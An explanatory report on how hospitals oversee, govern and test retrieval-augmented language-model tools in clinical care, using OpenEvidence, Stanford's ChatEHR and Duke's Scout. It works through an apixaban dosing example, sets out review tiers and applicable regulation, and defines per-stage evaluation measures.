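# Human oversight and safety monitoring of retrieval-augmented language models in clinical practice

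## How retrieval-augmented clinical systems work and fail

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer medical questions on its own, but those answers rely on patterns learned before a fixed date, and the doctor has no source to check. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches for documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them. The collection it searches is called the corpus, and the component that selects passages for each question is called the retriever.

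Clinicians use two kinds of retrieval-augmented system. A literature system answers medical questions from publications and guidelines. A record system answers questions about one patient from that patient's electronic health record, which holds notes, test results and prescriptions. Many questions need both sources. Calculating a drug dose by weight, for example, requires the dosing rule from the literature and the patient's weight from the record.

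### Literature systems and record systems

OpenEvidence is a popular literature system in the United States. According to Philip and Kurian's *OpenEvidence* (2026), it was released in 2023 and has partnerships with journals including NEJM, JAMA and the Lancet. Health professionals use it free of charge. UpToDate Expert AI draws on a narrower corpus, the articles in the clinical reference work UpToDate. It launched in September 2025, according to a comparison page by Vera Health, which runs a competing product.

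Vendors of literature systems publish little about their design. Another review of the platform, also titled *OpenEvidence*, has to rely on the founder, Daniel Nadler, who said its material came first from free publications by US agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, and later from licensed journals. The review presents all of this conditionally. The company does publicise its test results. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported a 100% score on MedQA, a set of exam-style questions. A hospital cannot learn from an exam score how the retriever ranks passages or how long a withdrawn guideline stays in the index.

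Hospitals have been more open about the record systems they built themselves. Stanford's ChatEHR and Duke's Scout both run inside Epic, the record software those hospitals use. The Shah Lab at Stanford counted more than 3,400 active ChatEHR users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026. At Duke, 2,635 people ran 80,465 tasks in Scout over 11 months, as Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*. Scout finds and summarises what is in the chart but does not diagnose or recommend treatment.

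The two kinds of system are becoming less distinct. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) built an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels that draws on patient data, local clinical documents and medical literature, and 28 physicians piloted it for a month (*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*). On 3 December 2026, OpenEvidence announced that any US hospital could integrate its platform into the record software for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

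### A dose question, step by step

Suppose a doctor wants the dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. She weighs 58 kg, and her serum creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 1.1 mg/dL. The US label sets the dose at 5 mg twice a day but lowers it to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or more, weight 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. She meets the age and weight criteria, so the label dose for her is 2.5 mg twice a day.

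Before a user asks a question, software splits each document in the corpus into passages and stores each passage with its source and date. It usually also stores an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Splitting a document can divide a rule between passages. For example, if one passage ends with "at least two of the following" and the next begins with the criteria, neither contains the whole rule.

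Next, the system forms a query, either using the doctor's own words or having a model rewrite them first. Details lost here are hard to recover. For example, the query "apixaban dose elderly" omits the patient's atrial fibrillation.

Then comes the search itself. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, compared the two common methods on Stanford records. A keyword method called BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Dense retrieval compares embeddings instead, typically by the cosine of the angle between the question's list of numbers, q, and the passage's list, p:

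cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

A value near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning, at least as the embedding represents it. Keyword search and dense retrieval fail in different ways. A keyword search for "apixaban" can miss a page that uses only the brand name, Eliquis. Dense retrieval will probably find that page, but it will also place the dosing for atrial fibrillation next to the dosing for clots in the leg, because the two passages are worded almost alike.

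The retriever passes only the top-ranked documents to the model. In Cahoon and colleagues' dense set-up, these were the top 50 documents, about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a document ranked 51st had no influence on the answer. Scout searches in several rounds, which engineers call an agentic approach. After each round, a model uses the results to select the next search across notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging notes.

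ChatEHR skips the ranking step. The user narrows the date range and data sources, and the platform fetches that part of the record live and loads it into the model. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), the engineers explored various retrieval methods, then moved to a different approach to improve accuracy and speed. The platform now splits the material among several simultaneous model calls, such as one for medications and another for laboratory results. ChatEHR stretches the usual meaning of RAG, since the user does much of the selecting. Loading everything can also hurt performance. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of clinical decisions from long records, models that read a patient's full history directly did worse than models that received only the relevant evidence.

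The model now has the question, the source material and an instruction to answer from that material. Because the instruction is only part of the prompt text, the model can still fill gaps with what it learned in training. Faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved material supports the answer's claims, so a faithful answer can still be wrong if its source is wrong. An unsupported claim is either a hallucination, which the source material does not contain, or an inaccuracy, which the source material contradicts.

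The last step is adding citations. Some systems have the model write reference markers as it generates the text, and others match finished sentences to passages afterwards. In both designs, the software produces the link between a sentence and its source, so the link can be wrong, like the rest of the output. In Scout, clicking a citation opens an "evidence card" with the note or data point cited for the claim.

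### Failures by stage

Each stage can produce a material error, meaning an error or omission that could change a clinical decision. The table illustrates six failures using the apixaban question.

| Failure | In the apixaban case | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, outdated or retracted source | The corpus holds the hospital's old anticoagulation protocol and lacks the new one | A fluent answer with a working citation. The date is the only clue, if the screen shows it. A retracted article looks like any other unless the system flags it |
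| Relevant passage not found | The weight of 58 kg is in a nursing note that ranks too low; an older clinic letter gives 64 kg | "5 mg twice daily", with a genuine citation to the letter and no sign that a newer weight exists |
| Irrelevant passage used | The retriever returns the dosing for clots in the leg, which starts at 10 mg twice a day | A dose that really does appear in the cited label, under another heading |
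| Source misread | The model turns "at least two of three criteria" into "all three" | The right source beside a wrong dose of 5 mg. The mistake is visible once the clinician opens the source |
| Correct source applied to the wrong patient | The woman has a mechanical heart valve, and the label does not recommend apixaban for such patients | A dose that matches its source exactly. Only the chart shows the problem |
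| Essential fact omitted | She takes the antifungal itraconazole, which the label advises against combining with the 2.5 mg dose | A correct dose with a correct citation, and nothing about the interaction |

Copying makes stale facts in patient records hard to recognise. Clinicians often carry text forward from an old note into a new one, which Cahoon and colleagues had to allow for when they built their test. A weight of 64 kg recorded last year can therefore appear in a note with today's date, and a retriever that ranks recent notes higher will rank that note higher too.

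Other facts are excluded before the search begins. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early summary tool at UC San Diego, built on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and limited to 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. The tool used discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes, so a weight recorded only in a nursing note could not reach the model. Models now accept far longer inputs, but similar limits remain. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out Scout's option to search a patient's whole history and replaced it with a two-year window. Whole-history tasks had cost a median of $1.51 each, compared with $0.13 for tasks using a 30-day window. A two-year window may miss a bad reaction to a drug four years ago if nobody has recorded it again since.

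In April 2026, Duke clinicians evaluating a task that drafts hospital discharge summaries found that the model occasionally misinterpreted doses written in prose in the notes and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, so only reviewers familiar with the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the error. Yeh and colleagues report that no affected output reached a patient's chart. Duke rewrote the task so that the model copies medication text word for word and calculates no doses.

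In May the same team found a fault that fits none of the six rows. A search component could fail partway through a task, after it had begun to return evidence. Because Scout checked for evidence only once, it could in principle have written an answer without any evidence to support it. The developers moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer.

A source can also be right for one country and wrong for another. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries ran standard OpenEvidence searches on ten common conditions, each stating their institution and location. Answers to searches from the United States agreed better with management guidelines than answers to searches from elsewhere. The study is small (80 evaluations, which the authors rated themselves), but the result is plausible because much of the known corpus is American.

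Omission may well be the most frequent of the six failures in record systems. Cahoon and colleagues found little fabrication in their test, but even the best combination of model and search method left out about a quarter of the facts that physicians had verified.

### What a citation can and cannot show

Citations let a clinician who doubts an answer check it against the chart with a click instead of searching by hand. ChatEHR users did not have citations at first; as of June 2025, the system's links back to the record were still in development (Armitage, 2025).

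The doctor still has to open the cited source, and doing so catches only some errors. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, warn of "apparent transparency". An answer can be literally accurate and still mislead by taking evidence out of context or omitting whatever counts against it. In the apixaban case, opening the source reveals the misread rule, and also the leg-clot dosing if the doctor reads the heading. It does not reveal the heart valve or the itraconazole, because the cited page is genuine and the answer's sentence agrees with it. The newer weight and the newer protocol are in documents that the citation does not link to. To catch these problems, the doctor has to check the chart or already know that something is missing.

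In July 2026 OpenEvidence began showing a quality grade for its sources, as Pennic (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*. The grade uses GRADE, an established scheme for rating medical evidence, and helps readers tell a large trial from a weak one. But the system's answer can still misstate an excellent trial or apply it to a patient the trial would have excluded. According to a summary by Jeannot (2026) in the French-language post *OpenEvidence*, JAMA's editors similarly cautioned in October 2026 that a reference does not guarantee that the evidence is interpreted correctly or applied correctly to the patient at hand.

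### Who asks, and about what

That editorial accompanied the first large study of how clinicians use such a system, which Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in JAMA on 15 October 2026. They analysed the use of OpenEvidence by about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who sent some 270 million queries in the two and a half years to the end of June 2026. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Physicians within ten years of graduation used it most relative to their share of the workforce.

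The researchers used a language model to sort the queries by purpose and topic. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of them, and diagnosis for only 13.9%. Treatment made up about a third of physicians' questions. Jeannot notes that most published evaluations of such tools concern diagnosis and exam questions, and concludes that the tools' reliability on treatments and doses is still largely unknown.

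Between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the asker's own field. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes in its account of the paper that the highest share was in emergency medicine. The 88% figure probably overstates the problem, since an emergency physician who asks about a heart drug is doing ordinary emergency work. Even 35% is a large share, though, and these askers have less knowledge to check an answer against. They may therefore be more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other available information shows that it is wrong.

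Three of the paper's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. These ties would be a bigger concern if the paper assessed quality rather than counting queries. Patel and colleagues measured use, not the accuracy of the answers or patient outcomes.

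## Assigning responsibility and setting the level of review

Before clinicians start using a retrieval-augmented system, the hospital has to decide which uses to allow and, for each one, who is responsible for it, who can switch it off and how much checking it needs. Approving a product does not settle these questions, because one product can serve very different purposes. A doctor can ask Scout for the date of a patient's last colonoscopy and then have it draft a discharge summary, where a mistake is much harder to notice.

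### Owners and off switches

Stanford manages fixed tasks and open chat separately. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, call the fixed tasks automations, which apply a set prompt to a set selection of data, for example to judge whether a patient is eligible for transfer. Because the team knows the task in advance, it can first build a test set with answers that clinicians have checked. This is not possible for a chat window that accepts any question, so Stanford asks chat users to watch a training video that stresses verifying the output, and then analyses the logs to learn what people ask.

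Each use needs a clinical owner who can recognize a wrong answer and has the authority to change or withdraw the prompt. For anticoagulant dosing, that could be the lead pharmacist. Each use also needs a technical owner, who controls the corpus and the model version. Some hospitals emphasize the clinician's responsibility instead. Sarah Lindenauer of Boston Children's Hospital told Arnett, editor of the trade magazine *24×7*, that the clinician bears all responsibility for any care decision. That rule makes clear who is responsible for a prescription, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for an outdated protocol in the corpus, which the prescriber cannot replace and may not know about.

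Security and clinical approval are also separate jobs. From January to April 2026, Duke's information security office tested whether patient data could leave Duke or cross between patients, and whether users could get the model to produce overtly harmful output. The office approved Scout on 3 April, and the compliance office and the committee that oversees clinical algorithms confirmed the approval on 27 April. Yeh and colleagues explain that the security review did not cover whether answers were clinically correct, which clinicians assessed separately for each task.

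Someone on duty must be able to stop a particular use of the system at any hour without convening a committee. Separate switches for a single saved prompt, a function such as drafting, and the whole system are helpful, because a person who can only shut down everything will hesitate. After a shutdown, the hospital has to find out who relied on the faulty output. Duke gives every saved prompt an identifier and logs each run with its response and citations, so the team can trace the users a fault may have affected.

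### Three questions that set the tier

In *Balancing Innovation and Control*, Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) propose human oversight in proportion to the possible harm to the patient. Harm is the natural starting point, but equally dangerous errors can differ greatly in how easy they are to find and how much time there is to look. A hospital can therefore sort uses into tiers by asking how much harm an error could cause, how easily a clinician could find it, and how much time the clinician would have.

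1. How much harm could an unnoticed error or omission cause? The topic of a question can be a poor guide. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, asked chatbots whether a return electrode for electrosurgery could go over a patient's shoulder blade. Several models answered yes, although that placement raises the risk of burns.
2. Can the clinician settle the answer by opening the cited source? If the danger is that something is missing, the answer is usually no.
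3. Does a proper check fit into the time before the clinician must act? If the check takes ten minutes and the decision is due in two, the review exists only on paper.

The first answer sets the starting tier: tier 1 for minor harm, tier 2 for a treatment error likely to be reversible, and tier 3 for serious or permanent harm. If the cited source cannot settle the answer, the use moves up one tier, to a maximum of tier 3. If there is no time for the check, the hospital allows the use only if the harm would be minor.

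In tier 1, clinicians open the source for any claim they act on. Tier 2 adds testing before release and a specified check at every use. Tier 3 also requires confirmation, independent of the system, from a second source or person. The table applies the method to three uses.

| Use | Harm from an unnoticed error | Does the cited source settle it? | Time | Tier and check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
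| Chart summary before a routine visit | Usually minor, because the doctor still takes a history and reviews the medications | No. It cannot reveal what the summary left out | Enough | Tier 2: compare with the allergy, medication and problem lists | Clinic lead |
| Guideline question, such as the first-choice drug for newly diagnosed high blood pressure | A less suitable treatment, which the doctor can change later | Mostly, if the doctor checks its date and the patients it covers | Enough | Tier 2: open the guideline and compare it with the patient | Guideline lead in the specialty |
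| Apixaban dose for the 82-year-old woman | A stroke or serious bleeding | No. Her weight, heart valve and other drugs are in the chart | Enough in a clinic | Tier 3: confirm the inputs in the chart and the dose in the label, then have a pharmacist check | Lead pharmacist |

Circumstances can change the level of review. If the patient is unconscious and clinicians must rely on the summary in place of a history, an omission could do serious harm, so the summary belongs in tier 3. If the woman on apixaban arrives with a severe bleed and the team needs the dose of a reversal drug within minutes, the hospital should not allow the question, and the team should use the emergency protocol instead.

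Hospitals can also make a system safer by narrowing its task, as Duke did when it revised its discharge task. For the woman, the system could copy her weight, creatinine and medication list, with dates, and leave the dose to the pharmacist.

This scheme is a working method that no trial has tested, and two committees could rate the same use differently. When they disagree, it is probably wise to start with the higher tier and move the use to a lower tier once audits support that.

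### Duke's staged approval

Duke has published unusually concrete rules for widening access to SmartTasks, which are prompts that users have saved for reuse. The rules require more evidence as more people use a prompt.

| Stage | Users | Evidence required | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | None beyond the approvals for Scout itself; the user validates the output at each use | The user |
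| Trial | About 1 to 5 | A rubric-based assessment of accuracy, completeness and relevance, with more than 85% success on all three across at least 5 patient cases | Local team |
| Limited launch | About 6 to 20 | At least 30 runs evaluated for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety; verification that the evaluation succeeded; educational material; results submitted to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which runs Scout | Local team with central review |
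| Duke Approved | All eligible users | Continuing automated fact-checking, consistency checks across cases and audits by an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers), with major findings reported to governance | Governance approval and a listing in the central library |

There is a good reason to tie evidence to reach. If a prompt runs n times a month, a share e of its answers contain a material error, and clinicians catch a share c of those errors, then

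undetected errors per month = n × e × (1 − c)

Suppose 2% of answers contain a material error and clinicians catch 60% of these errors. If a prompt runs 20 times a month, clinicians will miss an average of 0.16 errors a month, or about two a year. If it runs 2,000 times a month, they will miss an average of 16 a month.

The early thresholds are statistically weak. If each of the five cases is scored as pass or fail, "more than 85%" means all five must pass. A prompt that is accurate in only 80% of cases would pass all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Thirty runs are a better test, but if none produces a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). Yeh and colleagues call the thresholds pragmatic and acknowledge that nobody had independently validated them.

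By early August 2026, Duke's users had run 752 SmartTasks 15,322 times. Two of the 752 had full health-system approval, and the rest remained with individuals or small groups. Nearly all of these prompts therefore relied on checks by their users or local teams. These figures don't give a pass rate, because the framework started during the study and many clinicians write prompts only for themselves.

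SmartTasks accounted for only 19% of Scout's tasks. Another 26.5% used the same wording for more than one patient without using a saved prompt. These unsaved prompts can spread through a department by copy and paste without entering any of the four stages. A hospital that adopts Duke's scheme could search its logs for repeated wording and invite the people who wrote those prompts to register them.

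A bigger weakness is that the stages depend on the number of users rather than on possible harm. A risky prompt with one user needs no evidence of its own, while a harmless summary format shared by ten colleagues needs thirty evaluated runs. Duke's ban on dose calculations rules out one dangerous use for everyone, but a general rule would be safer. The tier could set the minimum evidence, even for a single user, and prompts with more users could require more.

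### Central and local control

Duke lets any user write prompts, and Yeh and colleagues defend that policy. They found that restrictions moved prompt-writing into personal documents, where it could not be monitored. Needs also differed between professions. Summaries made up half of attending physicians' tasks, while registered nurses most often asked Scout to evaluate or derive something, such as a score or a risk. A central office would struggle to judge such varied uses. It would also face a heavy workload, since evaluating thirty runs of each of the 752 saved prompts would require 22,560 evaluations.

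Stanford's automations show the benefits of central control. The team keeps a test set for each automation and reruns it whenever the underlying model is updated or withdrawn. A busy surgeon with a saved prompt is unlikely to do the same, and the prompt may remain after the surgeon leaves the hospital. A central team can also extend a correction to other users. Duke added its ban on dose calculations to Scout's general instructions, which protected users who had never seen the faulty task. However, central development is slower, and Stanford built seven automations in a year and a half.

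Nobody has compared the two approaches directly, and each hospital is describing its own system, but the work divides fairly naturally between clinicians and a central team. Clinicians in the specialty should write and test prompts, because they can recognise a plausible but wrong answer. The central team should manage the logs, the list of prohibited uses, the model and corpus versions, and the switch for the whole system. Duke recommends much the same arrangement, with open authorship, comprehensive logging and review in proportion to reach.

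### Binding law

In the United States, the binding text is a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that Congress added in December 2016. It exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if the software meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
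2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

The exemption is about the product and its intended use. It does not tell a hospital how to supervise its doctors.

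The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on hospitals. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that builds its own assistant, as the one in Brussels did, could be both.

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and authorities.

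These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products such as medical devices. Emergency triage systems are on the Act's stand-alone list, so the earlier date matters for them.

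Many clinical systems will fall under the later date, and some under neither. Software that counts as a medical device is generally high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it. A literature system that only searches and summarises publications might not count as a device. Whatever the risk level, providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, a softer duty than the earlier obligation to ensure it.

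England has two standards specifically for clinical risk in health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Both require a clinical risk assessment and rely on a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in this work. The current versions date from 2018.

Official descriptions of the legal force of DCB0129 and DCB0160 differ. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* states that developers are legally required to comply. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states more precisely that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which means they must take the standards into account and should have a good reason for departing from them. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, in force from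 July 2025, and extended the powers to IT suppliers from February 2026. Future versions will probably use both powers. NHS England concedes that the current standards do not adequately address AI. According to its *Clinical Risk Management*, the consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026.

### Advice

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US regulator interprets the four criteria. It was issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January, and it is not binding on the public or the agency. For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers state in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs the software needs, and how they developed and validated it. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. By that standard, a record system that cites last year's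 weight without indicating that it found no newer one gives the doctor too little information.

FDA also does not regard software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as meeting the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Its examples include software that assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote for patients at high risk, and software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. Software that recommends how to use a drug in line with its current label can be exempt if the clinician can review the basis, and answering a routine apixaban question looks much like that example.

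A system that returns only one dose may not meet the third criterion, which FDA interprets as covering options, not a single directive. Since January, however, the agency has said it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an FDA town hall on 11 March, Aneesh Deoras of FDA answers a question about language models. Deoras said that such software may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review, but that FDA has no specific recommendations on the usability tests that would demonstrate this. Makers therefore have considerable freedom to argue that a list of citations is enough. Studies would still be needed to establish whether clinicians actually carry out the review.

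The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has also issued advice. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements:

- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
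- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

The two organisations issued it as voluntary guidance, without a new accreditation standard, and announced more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. A hospital can use the list to find gaps in its arrangements, but the list contains no pass marks like Duke's.

### Products the hospital never bought

All these arrangements work best when the hospital knows its clinicians are using a system. Clinicians can use OpenEvidence on their own phones, so a hospital may have hundreds of users and no contract. Felix Busch of the Technical University of Munich told Arnett that hospitals should ask vendors whether they keep patient data or train on it, whether the hospital can lock the model version, whether the vendor announces updates, and whether the hospital can test them or roll them back. Without a contract, the hospital has little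 power to get answers and cannot insist on particular ones. It usually has no logs either, and it can block access only on its own network.

Legal responsibility is also less clear. The FDA criteria apply to the maker whether or not a hospital has paid. The EU Act also covers providers outside the Union that put systems on its market, as the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system "under its authority". A doctor in private practice fits that definition, but it is less obvious who the deployer is when a hospital employee uses a website that the hospital has neither approved nor forbidden. England's DCB0160 has a similar gap, because it assumes that an organisation has decided to deploy a system.

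A ban is the simplest response but probably a poor one. Duke's experience with restricted prompts suggests that people would keep using the tools secretly, and they would then be reluctant to report a bad answer. Boston Children's gave its staff an internal chatbot as an approved alternative to public ones. An alternative helps only if it does the same job, and a general chatbot without licensed journals may not satisfy a doctor used to OpenEvidence.

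A hospital can still govern a product it does not control. It can appoint an owner, publish a short list of allowed and prohibited uses based on the same tiers, and tell staff not to enter identifiable patient details. US privacy law generally requires a contract before an outside company handles such data on a hospital's behalf. The owner can also ask the product a fixed set of questions every month and compare the answers with ones that local experts have approved. This may show that an answer has changed, though not why. Clinicians should be able to report errors in these products through the same channel they use for any other system.

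Hospitals can agree terms with OpenEvidence before its new record integration allows the product to read charts. But the integration could also go unreviewed, because many hospitals examine software only when somebody asks to buy it. It would be safer to require a review at first clinical use, whatever the price.

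## Testing retrieval, citation and answers separately

A review before first clinical use has to include a test. The test is more useful if it separately scores the passages the retriever found, the passages the answer cites, and the answer itself. If experts mark only the answers, the score gives little idea of what to repair. A wrong apixaban dose, for example, can come from the corpus, the retriever or the model, and each fault needs a different fix, often by different people.

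Researchers seldom test retrieval, citation and answers separately. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a scoping review, covers 157 studies of retrieval-augmented systems in health care since January 2024. Only 47 of them (29.9%) tested retrieval separately, 41 (26.1%) checked whether the sources supported the answers, and 45 (28.7%) included a formal safety evaluation. Researchers ran 140 of the studies (89.2%) entirely offline. A hospital will therefore rarely find the figures it needs in the literature and will have to produce its own.

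### Building a baseline test

The test questions should come from the clinicians who will use the system, in their own words, because tidying the wording makes the test too easy. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, tested a system that searches guidelines from NICE, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. When it ranked the right passage poorly, the cause was generally a vague question, and busy doctors ask vague questions. The set should also include some questions that the corpus cannot answer, which Lewis and colleagues did not test. The right response to these is to say that the corpus does not contain the answer.

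For each question, two clinicians in the specialty list the essential facts, meaning the single statements that an adequate answer must contain. They work independently, before seeing any system's answer, and a third clinician settles disagreements. Each fact needs a source and a date. For the 82-year-old woman's apixaban dose, the list might contain five facts from the label and five from her chart:

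1. The usual dose in atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day.
2. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three criteria.
3. The criteria are age 80 or more, weight 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more.
4. The label does not recommend apixaban for patients with a mechanical heart valve.
5. The label advises against combining the 2.5 mg dose with certain drugs, including itraconazole.
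6. She has atrial fibrillation.
7. She is 82.
8. Her latest weight is 58 kg.
9. She has no mechanical heart valve.
10. She takes none of the interacting drugs.

Her creatinine is not on the list, because her age and weight already determine the dose. Choosing what to list takes clinical judgment. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had GPT-4o select essential facts from experts' explanations of exam questions. In a sample of 293 statements, it agreed with a medical student on 80.9%, which is probably too low for a hospital to let a model write the list.

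The hospital then runs the questions and saves the retrieved passages, the answers, the citations and the version of each component. It should also run the same model with retrieval switched off, as Kim and colleagues recommend, because retrieval can make answers worse. Graders should see the answers in random order without knowing which set-up produced them. A second grader should repeat part of the grading to show how often experts disagree.

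Checking 16 passages against ten facts takes 160 judgments per question, or 8,000 for 50 questions. Medical students can do this matching, as they did for Kim and colleagues, which leaves experienced clinicians free to grade the answers. Fifty questions give only a rough estimate. If the retriever finds nothing useful for five of them, the observed failure rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. The hospital can later use the same questions as the reference set it reruns after updates.

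### Measures for each stage

The measures below follow Kim and colleagues. A passage is relevant if it fully or partly supports at least one essential fact. The number of passages the retriever sends to the model is k.

Suppose the retriever returns 16 passages for the apixaban question, and four are relevant. The label's section on atrial fibrillation contains facts 1 to 3, and the hospital protocol repeats fact 1. A cardiology letter gives the patient's diagnosis and age, and a discharge summary repeats the diagnosis. Together the four passages support five of the ten facts. The answer cites five passages: the label section, the cardiology letter and three irrelevant passages about clots in the leg.

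| Measure | Definition | Apixaban question |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@k | Relevant passages in the top k ÷ k | 4 ÷ 16 = 25% |
| Coverage@k | Essential facts that the top k passages support ÷ all essential facts | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |
| Citation precision | Relevant cited passages ÷ all cited passages | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| Citation recall | Relevant retrieved passages that the answer cites ÷ all relevant retrieved passages | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |

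Miss@k is the share of all questions for which none of the top k passages is relevant. The two citation measures cover only passages that the retriever returned, so graders should count any other references separately and check that they exist.

Two more measures apply to the answer. Factuality is the share of its statements that are correct, and completeness is the share of essential facts it contains, with half credit for a fact it states partly. In a stricter version that scores whole answers, an answer counts as factual only if every statement is correct, and as complete only if it fully states every essential fact.

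Suppose the answer makes eight statements and one of them, the recommended dose of 5 mg, is wrong. Its factuality is 87.5% when scored by statement, but it fails when scored as a whole. The answer states the five retrieved facts in full. From its training, the model adds that some antifungals interact with apixaban, but it leaves out the restriction on the 2.5 mg dose, so that fact earns half credit. Completeness is 5.5 ÷ 10, or 55%.

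Some of these figures matter more than others. The dose is wrong because the retriever missed her weight, and only coverage, of the four measures in the table, shows this. The citation recall of 50% did no harm because the two uncited passages only repeated facts from the others. Low precision can also be harmless. If only one passage in the corpus answers a question, Precision@16 cannot exceed 6.25%, even if the retriever ranks that passage first. Her age and her heart valve also count equally in an average, so clinicians should mark the facts that would be dangerous to omit and report those separately.

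None of these measures shows whether a cited passage supports the sentence beside it. A passage can be relevant to the question and still be attached to the wrong claim. A hospital should therefore also measure citation support, the proportion of cited statements that their sources support.

### When retrieval made answers worse

Kim and colleagues applied these measures to 200 questions, half from patients on an online consultation platform and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered each question with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers. The corpus combined research articles, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia, and the retriever passed the top 16 passages to the model. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments. Nine medical students checked the passages and references, and nine residents or clinical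 fellows graded the answers.

Only 21.8% of those passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none was. Together, the 16 passages covered an average of 40.7% of the essential facts. Coverage was 53.6% for patients' questions and 27.8% for exam questions. An exam question often describes a patient's symptoms without naming the disease, so the passage needed to make the diagnosis may not resemble the question.

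Citations were also unreliable. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41.3% were relevant, and it cited 48.5% of the relevant ones available to it. Llama's figures were 43.0% and 27.4%. About 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's matched no retrieved passage. The researchers looked up a subset of these unmatched references and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

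With retrieval, the share of answers containing no false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. Counted by statement, GPT-4o's factuality fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The drop is larger when counted by answer because a single new error fails a whole answer. Completeness by statement fell by 5.3 points for Llama and 0.3 for GPT-4o. All these measures fell for both models, but the exact size of the drop in factuality is uncertain because the graders agreed only moderately about which statements were true (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.512, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

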